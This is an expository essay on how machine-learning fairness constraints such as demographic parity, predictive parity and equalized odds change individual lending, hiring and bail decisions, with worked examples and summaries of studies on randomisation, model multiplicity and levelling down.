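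One set of experiments used linear models trained with a penalty for violating demographic parity or equal opportunity, and varied the slack. In most cases, a group's average prediction didn't move steadily in one direction as the measured gap changed. If a group's average reverses direction, at least some members' predictions must have reversed too, though the averages don't show how many. For women in the census data, the average score sometimes fell while the share above the threshold rose.

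These 2019 results come from models trained in small batches, and the comparison doesn't subtract ordinary retraining noise, so some of the reversals may have nothing to do with the constraint. The second set of experiments is more convincing because retraining noise can't explain its results. Nachum and Jiang fitted one logistic regression per dataset, kept its scores fixed, and searched exhaustively for the best thresholds at each slack. In most cases, the thresholds still didn't move in a single direction.

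The way developers define the slack can also have odd effects. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) considers a rule that each group's false positive rate may be at most 125 percent of the overall rate. Suppose the overall rate is 8 percent, which sets the limit at 10 percent, and one group's rate is 12 percent. Training could satisfy the rule by increasing false positives among everyone else until the overall rate reached 9.6 percent. The group with the highest rate would be no better off. If the model decided whom to detain, more people who would not have reoffended would be in jail. The paper reports that defining the slack as a fixed number of percentage points tends to produce more reasonable solutions.

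### Why a lender might reject its safest applicants

Demographic parity and equal opportunity restrict how many people receive a favourable decision. Predictive parity instead equalises the repayment rate among approved borrowers (the positive predictive value) across groups.

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, derived the most profitable way to equalise it. Suppose the lender has settled on a common repayment rate *t*. If each repaid loan earns *g* and each default costs *l*, its profit from *n* loans is

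$$n\,[\,t g - (1-t)\,l\,].$$

The lender can now choose only *n*, so if lending at a repayment rate of *t* is profitable, it should approve as many people as possible in each group while keeping their average probability of repaying at *t*.

Usually *t* is higher than the group's overall repayment rate. The lender then starts with the safest applicants and works downwards until the average falls to *t*, which gives an ordinary threshold. But *t* can also be lower than the group's overall rate. Suppose the target is 0.50 and five applicants have repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.58. Approving everyone makes the average too high, and so does any ordinary threshold. The lender can bring the average down with the fewest lost loans by rejecting the safest applicant, since the other four average exactly 0.50. The best rule is therefore an upper bound, which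 approves everyone *below* a certain probability.

A lender would accept such a low *t* if the group was small and the lender's other customers were riskier. In one of Baumann and colleagues' simulations, a repaid loan earns 7 and a default costs 3, so the baseline approves everyone with a repayment probability above 0.30. About 40 percent of the larger group would repay, compared with about 60 percent of the smaller group, which is a tenth of the size. The most profitable common repayment rate among approved applicants is 56 percent. The lender reaches it by raising the larger group's threshold to 0.37 and approving only those in the smaller group with a probability below 0.84.

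The distributions in the simulation imply that the safest 12 percent of the smaller group lose their loans and the riskiest 8 percent gain one, while about 12 percent of the larger group also lose theirs. If the lender used an ordinary threshold in the smaller group, approved borrowers in that group would repay at least 60 percent of the time. To match that rate, the lender would have to set a threshold of about 0.44 for the larger group, and about 24 percent of that group would lose their loans. The lender does choose this option when the groups are equally large.

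A member of the smaller group with a 0.85 probability of repaying would struggle to understand her rejection, because she is rejected for being too likely to repay. The usual advice to rejected applicants, to pay down debts and build a better credit record, would move her further from approval.

If the lender has a fixed number of loans to give, the constraint does even less to determine which individuals get them. For a given *t* and *n*, the formula gives the same profit for every selection with the required average probability. The lender could approve people who all have probabilities near *t*, or a mixture of very safe and very risky applicants, with no financial reason to prefer either.

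*Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives a test for when this can't happen. Ordinary thresholds are optimal if, under the baseline, the approved members of every group repay at least as often as any other group would *as a whole*. The running example only just passes, because approved borrowers in group B repay 80 percent of the time and so would group A as a whole. The simulation fails because the approved members of one group repay 51 percent of the time, while another group as a whole would repay 60 percent of the time. Lenders with costly defaults and employers with few vacancies will often pass, because they approve only people well above average. Zeng and colleagues recommend considering a different fairness measure when the condition isn't met.

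### More detention for the disadvantaged group

Upper bounds arise only under unusual conditions, but predictive parity can also harm a disadvantaged group through ordinary thresholds. Baumann and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, in which 49 percent of non-Caucasian and 40 percent of Caucasian defendants reoffended. A positive decision here means detention, so a lower threshold is worse for the defendant. The researchers found the best thresholds under two constraints. Predictive parity requires detained people to reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and false omission rate parity requires the same of released people.

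| Which error is worse | Threshold without a constraint | Equal rates among the detained (Caucasian / non-Caucasian) | Equal rates among the released (Caucasian / non-Caucasian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.57 / 0.47 |
| Wrongful detention, ten times | 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.62 |
| Wrongful release, ten times | 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

The threshold for non-Caucasian defendants fell in four of the six cases and stayed the same, to two decimal places, in the other two. The clearest example is in the bottom row, where, with a shared threshold of 0.15, detained non-Caucasians reoffended 50 percent of the time and detained Caucasians 42 percent. To bring these rates together, the model has to detain more low-risk non-Caucasians and release more low-risk Caucasians. It detains a non-Caucasian defendant with a 6 percent risk and releases a Caucasian defendant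 with a 26 percent risk. Baumann and colleagues add that if the non-Caucasian group were much smaller, the best rule would be an upper bound, which would release the group's highest-risk defendants.

Demographic parity would have moved the thresholds the other way, because non-Caucasians were already detained more often. When two groups share a threshold, the group with the higher rate of positive outcomes usually has the higher predictive value, so equalising predictive values lowers the threshold for a positive decision in that group and raises it in the other. In lending, the disadvantaged group usually has the lower repayment rate, so it becomes harder for its members to get a loan. In bail decisions, it usually has the higher recorded rate of reoffending, so it becomes easier to detain its members. If heavier policing inflates that recorded rate, the constraint leads to more detention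 because of the inflated figures.

The pattern doesn't always hold, because it depends on the whole distribution of scores. In another simulation, the group with the slightly lower repayment rate had the higher predictive value, and the constraint lowered that group's threshold.

### Equalising both predictive values

Some researchers require equal rates among both those selected and those not selected, a criterion called sufficiency. Let *p* be the repayment rate among approved applicants and *q* the rate at which rejected applicants would have repaid. If a share π of a group would repay overall, the share the lender approves has to be

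$$\mu = \frac{\pi - q}{p - q}.$$

Since *p* and *q* are the same for both groups, the gap in approval rates equals the gap in repayment rates divided by *p* − *q*. In the running example, 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B would repay, a gap of 40 points. Because *p* − *q* is at most 1, sufficiency requires a gap in approval rates of at least 40 points, compared with 20 at baseline, as long as approved applicants repay more often than rejected ones would. If *p* is 90 percent and *q* is 30 percent, the lender would have to approve 83 percent of group A and 17 percent of group B.

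The formula fixes how many people the lender approves in each group, and *p* fixes their average probability of repaying. A single threshold usually can't meet both requirements. If *p* is 90 percent and the top 83 percent of group A would repay 93 percent of the time, the lender has to replace some safe applicants with riskier ones. Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule under sufficiency approves riskier applicants over safer ones in every group but one.

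Their proof assumes that scores vary continuously, but COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) solves the problem exactly for scores with a limited number of values. On the COMPAS data, the most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency selects every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more. The share of selected Black defendants who reoffend falls from 68 to 64 percent because the lower cut-off adds lower-risk people. No cut-off produces the required result for white defendants, but a cut-off of 6 comes closest.

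Another test of the method used American credit scores. Without a constraint, 91 percent of approved white borrowers and 79 percent of approved Black borrowers repaid. Under sufficiency, both figures were 91 percent, and overall accuracy fell from 88.2 to 86.8 percent. Because the rule for Black borrowers was still a threshold, raising their repayment rate required raising the threshold and approving fewer of them. The share of rejected Black applicants who would have repaid rose from 13 to 23 percent.

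## Random flips and the arbitrary choice between fair models

In the cases so far, a person's score, features and group determined whether a constraint changed the decision about her. Chance can also determine this. Some methods deliberately flip decisions at random. Others can produce many different fair models from the same data, and the random seed used in training may determine which one the developer gets.

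### Flipping a fixed share of decisions

Hardt and colleagues showed how to achieve equalized odds (equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups) without retraining the model or seeing its scores. The lender needs past records with true outcomes to set up the method, which then uses only the baseline model's yes-or-no decision and the applicant's group.

For each group, the lender chooses the probability *s* that a baseline yes stays a yes, and the probability *r* that a baseline no becomes a yes. If the baseline has a true positive rate *t* and a false positive rate *f* in that group, the new rates are

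$$t' = s\,t + r\,(1-t), \qquad f' = s\,f + r\,(1-f).$$

With two groups, the lender has four probabilities to choose. Finding the cheapest choice that gives both groups the same *t*′ and the same *f*′ is a small linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

The baseline in the running example already satisfies equalized odds, so this example uses a different lender. It has two groups of 1,000 applicants, and half of each group would repay. In group A, the baseline approves 80 percent of good borrowers and 20 percent of bad ones. In group B, it approves 60 percent of good borrowers and 30 percent of bad ones. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best way to satisfy equalized odds is to leave group B alone and give group A the same rates as B. The lender does this by keeping each approval in A with probability 0.7 and turning each rejection into an approval with probability 0.2.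 On average, this has the following effect in group A.

| | Would repay (500) | Would default (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved under the baseline | 400 | 100 |
| Lose the loan at random | 120 | 30 |
| Gain a loan at random | 20 | 80 |
| Approved under the fair model | 300 (60%) | 150 (30%) |

The lender flips 250 decisions in group A, and its errors there rise from 200 to 350. Nothing changes in group B, because random flips can't make predictions more accurate.

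Suppose the baseline approved everyone who scored above 0.5. An applicant in A who scored 0.95 has the same 30 percent chance of losing her loan as one who scored 0.51. Applicants who scored 0.49 and 0.05 both have a 20 percent chance of gaining one. The procedure can't treat the applicants in each pair differently because it doesn't use the score.

The lender would produce the same probabilities if it followed the baseline for a random half of group A and, for the other half, ignored the application and approved 40 percent of people by lottery. A baseline yes then stays a yes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and a baseline no becomes a yes with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. One of the procedures that Jiang and Dobriban proposed in 2025 mixes existing decisions with a fully random classifier in this way.

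Randomisation also complicates the measurement of individual change. Before the draw, everyone in A whom the baseline approved faces the same 30-percentage-point drop in their chance of a loan. After the draw, 150 of them have lost a loan and 350 have lost nothing. If the lender ran the procedure twice on the same applicants, about 435 people would have their decision changed at least once, but only about 65 of them (15 percent) both times. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) lists such inconsistency among the practical limitations of random decisions. Someone in A whom the baseline rejects would have a 67 percent chance of at least one approval if she applied five times.

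### Coin tosses between two thresholds

A lender that has the scores can limit the lottery to people with middling scores. For each group, Hardt and colleagues draw an ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. Each threshold is one point on the curve, and equalized odds requires the groups to be at the same point. If two curves don't cross, they share only their ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody.

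Mixing two thresholds at random lets a group reach points below its ROC curve. For example, a lender may reject everyone in the group who scores below 0.4, approve everyone above 0.8, and toss a weighted coin for those in between. An applicant who scores 0.95 then can't be rejected at random. The best point that all groups can reach lies on the lowest curve, so the group with the least accurate predictions at that point gets an ordinary threshold, and the lender tosses coins for some members of the other groups.

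Equal opportunity doesn't need this lottery if scores vary continuously, because a single threshold in each group can then reach any true positive rate. Equalized odds doesn't need it either if the groups' ROC curves cross at a suitable point.

Researchers still use randomised post-processing. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes post-processing as a standard tool for constraints on error rates and uses a randomised form to equalise those rates. One reason to keep the randomness is that requiring deterministic decisions can lower accuracy or leave the constraint slightly unmet, as Zhang and colleagues note.

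### Equal odds for groups, unequal odds for individuals

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examined the two-threshold method on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used. In their example, white applicants with credit scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50 percent chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.

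Between the two thresholds, a higher score does not raise an applicant's chance of approval. The lender also wastes information, since it could make fewer errors by favouring applicants with higher scores.

Small and colleagues also object that the jumps at the thresholds violate individual fairness, Dwork and colleagues' requirement that similar people have similar chances. If half a point of credit score makes almost no difference to how likely someone is to repay, it shouldn't make a 50-percentage-point difference to their chance of a loan. But this objection applies at least as strongly to an ordinary threshold, where the chance jumps from 0 to 100 percent in one step, while the coin toss splits that jump into two smaller ones.

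Small and colleagues' remaining complaint is that the example violates what they call individual odds, which would require every chance of approval that exists in one group to exist in the others. Some Black applicants have a 97.2 percent chance of a loan, which no white applicant has, and some white applicants have a 50 percent chance, which no Black applicant has. They describe this requirement as a relatively weak notion of fairness, and it is hard to see who is harmed when it fails. White applicants above the upper threshold are certain of a loan, which is better than a 97.2 percent chance. The complaint about ignored scores is stronger, and Small and colleagues' remedy addresses it by making the chance of approval rise smoothly with the score.

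### Five questions about a fair model

A lender that runs a deliberate lottery knows each applicant's odds of approval, but nobody may know those odds when the lender uses one of many possible fair models. If that model rejects an applicant, the only way to find out whether the applicant could easily have been approved is to train other models.

Krco and colleagues designed FRAME to make these differences visible. It compares a fair model with its baseline by asking five questions:

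- How many people's decisions changed?
- In each group, how many changed for the better and how many for the worse?
- What share of people does the fair model accept?
- Which kinds of people had their decisions changed?
- Does the gap persist within some subgroups?

The experiments used US census data on income, the COMPAS data on reoffending, Dutch census data on occupations, and two banking datasets, one on customers who take out term deposits and one on credit card defaults. The fairness constraint concerned race in COMPAS, age in the term deposit data and sex in the other three. The baseline was a neural network.

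Krco and colleagues ran five methods for reaching demographic parity ten times each, adjusting the settings so that all five had similar accuracy and parity. Goethals and colleagues also tested four of these methods, at default settings: Learning Fair Representations, Adversarial Debiasing, Reject Option Classification and Threshold Optimization. The fifth, Exponentiated Gradient Reduction, trains a series of models with different penalties for the gap between groups and combines them.

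The table gives the average percentage of people whose decision each method changed, followed by the percentage whose decision it changed in all ten runs.

| Dataset | Fair Representations | Adversarial | Exponentiated Gradient | Reject Option | Threshold Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | 11.7 / 2.4 | 11.6 / 4.2 | 18.9 / 0.06 | 11.2 / 11.2 | 8.6 / 8.5 |
| Term deposits | 8.8 / 7.3 | 8.2 / 1.2 | 9.4 / 0.16 | 1.7 / 1.7 | 3.8 / 2.7 |
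| COMPAS | 24.5 / 3.3 | 16.5 / 1.5 | 31.1 / 29.7 | 13.6 / 13.6 | 16.0 / 13.5 |
| Credit cards | 6.7 / 4.2 | 7.4 / 3.1 | 18.4 / 0.03 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.6 |
| Dutch census | 25.8 / 4.6 | 20.7 / 13.0 | 27.4 / 0.01 | 47.7 / 47.7 | 18.2 / 17.3 |

Krco and colleagues highlight that Exponentiated Gradient changed the decision for 31 percent of people on COMPAS. But that model was right only 62 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the baseline and 73 percent for Adversarial Debiasing, so many of the flips may reflect a poor model more than the attempt to achieve parity.

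The 47.7 percent for Reject Option on the Dutch data is probably a mistake. In the same study, the method left women's acceptance rate unchanged and lowered men's from 65 to 31 percent. If it only turned men's acceptances into rejections, it changed at most 35 percent of decisions.

### How much the choice of run matters

Reject Option always changes the same people's decisions because it applies a fixed rule to finished scores. Threshold Optimization is almost as stable when the goal is demographic parity. Under equalized odds, it has to randomize some decisions, and its results become much less stable. On the census data, it changed an average of 4.6 percent of decisions per run, but only 1.6 percent were changed in all ten runs.

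Methods that train a new model are even less stable. On COMPAS, Adversarial Debiasing changed the decisions of about 165 people in every 1,000, but only 15 had their decisions changed every time the model was trained. These figures include changes that ordinary retraining would cause without any debiasing.

Requiring a change in all ten runs is also a strict test. Suppose a method always affects the same set of people, and each of them has a 90 percent chance of a changed decision in any one run. Only 35 percent of them would then have a changed decision in all ten runs, which is 39 percent of the average number changed per run. The figure for Adversarial Debiasing on the census data is close to this, at 36 percent. By the same calculation, the chance per run would be about 77 percent for the COMPAS figures and only about 53 percent for Exponentiated Gradient on the census data. In its original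 form, Exponentiated Gradient picks one of its component models at random for each decision, which may explain much of the instability.

Fewer than 9 percent of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them, but this overlap depends partly on how many people each method affects. On the credit card data, Reject Option changed 0.4 percent of decisions and Exponentiated Gradient changed 18.4 percent, so the overlap could not have been much more than 2 percent even if everyone affected by the first had also been affected by the second. On the census data, the numbers of people affected would have allowed an overlap of about 45 percent, so the low overlap there shows that the methods changed decisions for largely different people.

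### Flips that don't help parity

A flip moves the census model towards parity if it gives a woman a favourable decision or takes one away from a man. Under Exponentiated Gradient, more than 37 percent of the flips moved it away from parity, affecting about 70 people in every 1,000. Under Learning Fair Representations, more than 15 percent did.

Krco and colleagues suggest that such flips may be side effects of larger changes that a model needs to stay accurate. That seems unlikely for Exponentiated Gradient in this experiment, because its accuracy was 77 percent, while the three other methods with reported accuracy all exceeded 81 percent. When the researchers replaced the neural networks with gradient-boosted trees, it reached 84.6 percent accuracy and selected men and women at almost equal rates. A large share of unhelpful flips may therefore mean that a method works poorly with a particular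 kind of model.

The methods also changed decisions for people with different characteristics. The researchers compared women whose decisions only Learning Fair Representations changed with women whose decisions only Adversarial Debiasing changed. A simple linear model could tell the two sets apart very well, mainly by marital status, relationship status and education. But when the researchers retrained the methods, different features separated the two sets, so neither method consistently favours a particular group, such as married women, that a developer could look up in advance.

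A model can also pass the fairness test for women and men overall but leave a large gap between young women and young men. Across the census data, the fair models brought the lower selection rate to at least 90 percent of the higher one. Among people under 26, the ratio was below 50 percent for every method except Reject Option, which did slightly better.

### Why a constraint can increase disagreement

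A fairness constraint can increase disagreement among the best available models, even though it only rules models out. Long and colleagues give a simple example in which a developer has to choose one threshold for everybody. Without a constraint, exactly one threshold makes the fewest errors. At that threshold, the gap between the groups, averaged over their true and false positive rates, is 15 points. The constraint allows only 10 points, which rules out that threshold. The best remaining options are one threshold on each side of it, with equal accuracy and equal gaps. Anyone who scores between these two thresholds gets a yes under one and a no under the other, and the developer's criteria don't favour either.

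They also prove that, in principle, accurate models that satisfy a group fairness constraint can disagree about every person. In their example, ten models are each wrong about a different tenth of every group. All ten are 90 percent accurate in every group, so they satisfy a constraint that requires equal accuracy across groups. Yet every person gets a wrong prediction from one model and a correct one from the other nine. No realistic training process would produce this set, but it shows that good accuracy and group fairness alone don't guarantee stable individual decisions.

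Their experiments come closer to practice. One used 50,000 records from a Brazilian university entrance exam, with race as the protected attribute. The researchers trained ten baselines with different seeds and applied several fairness methods to each. The average gap in error rates fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67 to 66 percent. Under two of the methods, Reject Option and Reduction, scores varied less across seeds than before for about half of the people but much more for the other half. Reduction is the approach behind the Exponentiated Gradient method that was so unstable in Krco and colleagues' experiments. A third method, Leveraging, gave the same decision across seeds for 90 percent of people.

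On American high school data, Reduction produced almost the same spread of scores whether the developers enforced the constraint strictly or leniently, and both versions differed clearly from the baseline.

Part of the increase may come from measuring it by the standard deviation of each person's score across seeds. The fair models' scores cluster near 0 and 1, and some of the methods output only 0 or 1. If a baseline gives a student 0.48 with one seed and 0.52 with another, the standard deviation is tiny, even though the decision changes at a threshold of 0.5. A method that outputs only decisions would give the same student a 0 and a 1, and the standard deviation would be very large. Comparing decisions before and after the intervention would avoid this problem.

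### People near the threshold and in small groups

In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) worked out which people are most affected by the choice between models. They considered every way of assigning a yes or no to each person in a dataset and kept the assignments whose expected accuracy was within a chosen tolerance of the best.

If someone has a probability *p* of a good outcome, flipping the best decision for her lowers the expected number of correct predictions by |2*p* − 1|. That is 0.10 for a person with a probability of 0.55, and 0.90 for one with 0.95. In a dataset of 1,000 people, an accuracy tolerance of 2 percentage points allows 20 extra expected errors, which is enough to flip the decisions for 200 people with a probability of 0.55 but only 22 with 0.95.

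Dai and colleagues then calculate how often a person's decision differs from the best one across all the models they kept. In a large dataset, the share of models that flip her is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,C\,|2p-1|}},$$

where *C* gets smaller as the tolerance grows. For someone with a probability of exactly 0.5, half of the models say yes and half say no. Further from 0.5, the chance of a flip falls, and it falls more slowly when the tolerance is larger. In a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, a tolerance of 0.1 points put almost nobody outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6 at risk. With a tolerance of 2 points, people anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 had a noticeable chance of a flip, and an average model changed 12 percent of decisions.

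The experiments of Krco and colleagues fit this pattern, since most of their methods mainly changed decisions about which the baseline was least confident.

A group with many members whose scores are near 0.5 is more exposed to arbitrary flips. When developers seek parity as well as accuracy, group size also matters, because each flip in a small group closes more of the gap. In the German data, a randomly chosen model with a tolerance of 0.4 points flipped 6.2 percent of women and 5.1 percent of men. The model that best reduced the gap at that tolerance flipped 11.6 percent of women and 3.3 percent of men.

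The search Dai and colleagues use flips decisions only in the direction that narrows the gap. Women were the disadvantaged group, so the 11.6 percent were women who gained a favourable decision, and the 3.3 percent were men who lost one. Dai and colleagues treat the larger figure for women as an additional inequity. The women's results may have been more arbitrary, but none of these women lost a favourable decision.

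The pattern also differs between datasets. In the US census data, more men than women were near the threshold, so random models flipped decisions about men more often. Searching for parity made the two groups' exposure to flips more equal.

These calculations include models that no training method would produce, such as one that gives two identical applicants opposite decisions. Dai and colleagues warn that the people most exposed to changed decisions across this enormous set of models may not be the ones whose decisions change in a real search.

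### Choosing the model that harms fewest people

Multiplicity also lets developers choose, from several models that are equally accurate and equally fair to groups, the one under which the fewest people lose. Dai and colleagues compared searching deliberately for a fairer model with drawing models at random. In the German data and a much larger set of health records, a deliberate search could eliminate the gap in selection rates while reducing accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Models drawn at random within the same accuracy tolerance had much larger gaps. In the German data, the fairest of 40 random models reduced the gap by only 46 percent, even with a tolerance of 2 percentage points.

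Their search aimed to reduce the gap between groups, not the number of people who lose. Results from Krco and colleagues give some idea of what a developer could do about losses. The table shows how three methods changed each group's acceptance rate from the baseline, in percentage points. For COMPAS, acceptance means a prediction that the person won't reoffend.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Men, or white defendants | Women, or Black defendants |
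|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | Fair Representations | 81.7% | −10.5 | +9.1 |
| | Adversarial | 83.2% | −13.4 | +5.4 |
| | Reject Option | 82.3% | −18.6 | 0 |
| COMPAS | Fair Representations | 70.0% | −19.8 | +20.6 |
| | Adversarial | 73.1% | −13.5 | +17.0 |
| | Reject Option | 69.8% | −32.5 | 0 |
| Dutch census | Fair Representations | 73.6% | −22.4 | +13.7 |
| | Adversarial | 74.2% | −26.8 | +6.9 |
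| | Reject Option | 74.9% | −34.5 | 0 |

On the US census data, if a developer chose Learning Fair Representations over Reject Option, about 8 fewer men in every 100 would lose an acceptance and 9 more women in every 100 would gain one, while accuracy would fall by 0.6 points. This supports the reply, but no method was best on every dataset. On COMPAS, white defendants lost the fewest acceptances under Adversarial Debiasing, which was also the most accurate method but left a somewhat larger gap between the groups than the other two. Developers would therefore have to compare the methods again for each dataset. The figures are also net changes, so they may understate how many people lose acceptances.

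A method that changes more decisions can harm fewer people if more of its changes are gains. Threshold Optimization changed the fewest decisions on the US census data, but Krco and colleagues found that it closed the gap there largely by rejecting men.

Knowing how many people lose out also doesn't settle who they should be. On the census data, Learning Fair Representations changed the decisions of 11.7 percent of people in an average run, but only 2.4 percent of people had their decisions changed in every run. A developer could tell a man who lost his acceptance that fewer men do so under this method than under Reject Option. But she couldn't give him a reason for using this run instead of another in which he was accepted and someone else was rejected.

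The number of people in this position varies a lot. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that someone will return to prison. Using records of 17,500 releases, they trained simple scoring systems and found 78 that were nearly as accurate as the best and had small gaps in error rates between groups. These models gave very different weights to the same facts about a person.

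On 1,881 people released in 2019, two models picked at random agreed 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent of people. This is much more agreement than in the theoretical worst case. But among the remaining 30 percent of people, two random models disagreed about three times in ten. The search may have missed models that disagree more, since it kept at most ten models from each starting point and never allowed progress in rehabilitation to raise a person's risk score.

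Singh and Castillo then used the disagreement in prisoners' favour by giving each person the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models. Someone counts as high-risk only if their score is high in every model. Compared with a scoring system trained for accuracy alone, this method lowered the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high-risk from 43 to 28 percent, or about 200 people in the test data. The share of reoffenders labelled low-risk rose from 17 to 31 percent, or about 75 people. Overall accuracy rose from 65 to 71 percent, partly because most people don't reoffend.

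This policy gives a reason for each person's result that doesn't depend on which model the developers happened to train. It works because a prison service can label any number of people low-risk, although the public bears the risk of the extra mistakes. A lender willing to accept more defaults could similarly approve everyone whom at least one fair model approves. An employer with ten vacancies would still have to choose among the people whom at least one model recommends.

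## When some people lose and nobody gains

In the running example, the lender can reach demographic parity by rejecting 160 more people in group A and approving no additional people in group B. This is levelling down, which means reaching parity by making some people worse off and nobody better off. It also happens without any model, as when the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its public pools after being told to desegregate them.

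In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) describe the Jackson case and argue that group fairness methods routinely level down. They use the term more broadly, for any loss to a better-off group that isn't needed to help a worse-off one, even if the worse-off group gains from other changes at the same time.

Whether anyone has to lose depends on whether the organisation can hand out more of what it offers. The most profitable way for the lender to reach parity is to reject 32 more people in group A and approve 32 more in group B. If it has money for only 460 loans, each new loan in group B means one fewer in group A. If it can raise more money, it could instead approve 40 more people in group B and keep every loan in group A. On the earlier figures, taking loans from 32 people in group A rather than doing this saves the lender about as much as it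 earns from three repaid loans.

### How the loss arises

Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than white ones. Suppose that 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and that the model flags 60 of those Black patients and 80 of those white patients. The hospital can change the label from low risk to high risk for the Black patients about whom the model is least certain. This leads to some unnecessary scans but catches, say, 10 more cancers. At some point, further relabelling would send too many healthy people for scans to be worthwhile. The hospital can still close the remaining gap by relabelling white patients as low risk until it misses 10 cancers it would have caught, but this doesn't benefit any Black patients.

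Few doctors would choose this, but a search for the most accurate model with equal detection rates can lead to it. Detection rates of 70 in both groups satisfy the constraint as well as rates of 80 in both. Reaching 80 in both groups means relabelling Black patients who are probably healthy, which reduces accuracy more than relabelling a few uncertain patients in each group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues looked for levelling down in practice by running example code from two open-source libraries, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. On the US census data, they equalised selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. Women were the better-off group for true negative rates. Because one group gained each time, these results aren't levelling down in the narrow sense. The researchers also acknowledge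 that they couldn't tell from the rates alone whether the other group's loss was necessary.

The researchers tested this by replacing parity with a floor, a minimum selection rate that every group must reach. On the census data, raising the floor brought women's selection rate up to men's without changing the decisions for men. The result was less accurate than ordinary parity, and the researchers measured it on the training data. Still, it shows that the men's losses were avoidable if the organisation can select more people, which an employer with ten vacancies can't do.

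Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods for image recognition reduced the true positive rate in every group. The methods estimated error rates on the training images, where a large model makes almost no errors, so those estimates could not reliably identify a fairer model. The methods probably narrowed the gap between groups just by making the model worse.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some cases. Benton County, Oregon, once suspended all marriage licences while courts considered a dispute over same-sex marriage, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. A developer could similarly withhold good performance from the majority until a company fixed the model for everyone else. But that has to be done deliberately, and most levelling down in machine learning is an unnoticed by-product.

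### What happens to group selection rates

Experiments with particular libraries can't separate the effect of a constraint from the effect of imperfect training. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing the most accurate rule that satisfies a constraint when everyone's probabilities are known exactly. They covered three constraints that equalise a single rate: demographic parity, equal opportunity, and predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates.

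Let *r* be the rate that the constraint equalises, and call the group with the higher baseline rate the advantaged group. If the rule may use group membership, then for any data

$$r_{\text{adv}}(\text{fair}) \le r_{\text{adv}}(\text{baseline}), \qquad r_{\text{dis}}(\text{fair}) \ge r_{\text{dis}}(\text{baseline}).$$

This follows from the optimal thresholds, which only remove approvals in the advantaged group and only add them in the disadvantaged group. The groups' selection rates change in the same directions, and tightening the constraint never reverses these changes.

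The theorem allows cases in which the disadvantaged group gains nothing. Take two groups of 500 people with a 10-point gap in selection rates, and suppose that each 0.01 of score above the threshold contains 1 percent of the advantaged group. If nobody in the disadvantaged group has a score between the threshold and 0.10 below it, the most accurate way to reach parity is to reject 50 people in the advantaged group. The disadvantaged group's threshold also falls by 0.10, but that selects nobody new. So even the best attribute-aware rule can level down in the narrow sense. Cruder rules also do this. In Krco and colleagues' experiments, Reject Option lowered men's acceptance rate and left women's unchanged.

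A group's selection rate can also rise while the share of its selected people who have a good outcome falls. Yang and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, this share never falls in the advantaged group and never rises in the disadvantaged one. In the running example, the share of approved borrowers who repay rises from 96 to about 98 percent in group A and falls from 80 to about 75 percent in group B. Group B gets more loans but also has more defaults, and Yang and colleagues warn that this could make the group look riskier to lenders in future.

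### Masked candidates

None of these guarantees holds when the rule can't use group membership. An attribute-blind rule treats people according to how closely their other features resemble those of a group, so both groups can end up worse off.

Suppose each group has 500 applicants. Half of the 1,000 files indicate a 90 percent chance that the applicant belongs to group A, and the other half indicate a 90 percent chance of group B. With a threshold of 0.5, the baseline approves 240 people in A and 160 in B. Of the files that probably belong to A, 100 score between 0.5 and 0.6, while none of the files that probably belong to B score between 0.4 and 0.5.

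Rejecting those 100 people closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Approving anyone whose file looks like B's would mean going below 0.4, which would reduce accuracy more. Ten of the 100 belong to group B, so both groups lose loans and nobody gains one. If the 100 people were instead just below the threshold with files that look like B's, and nobody with other files were just above it, the lender would approve those 100 and both groups would gain loans.

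| | Loans in group A | Loans in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 240 | 160 |
| Fair model, if the people near the threshold look like A | 150 | 150 |
| Fair model, if the people near the threshold look like B | 250 | 250 |

Yang and colleagues call candidates "masked" when their features suggest the wrong group. The masked candidates here are the 10 members of B who lose a loan in the second row of the table and the 10 members of A who gain one in the third row. A lender that applied group thresholds to the same scores would not have rejected those 10 members of B.

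The theorem's conditions are very demanding. Its guarantee that both rates fall requires a baseline that approves nobody whose file looks like the disadvantaged group's, and its guarantee that both rise requires one that approves everybody whose file looks like the advantaged group's. The lender above meets neither condition, so both rates can also fall or rise together in other cases, whenever the people whose decisions change all resemble one group. The theorem doesn't show how common this is in real data.

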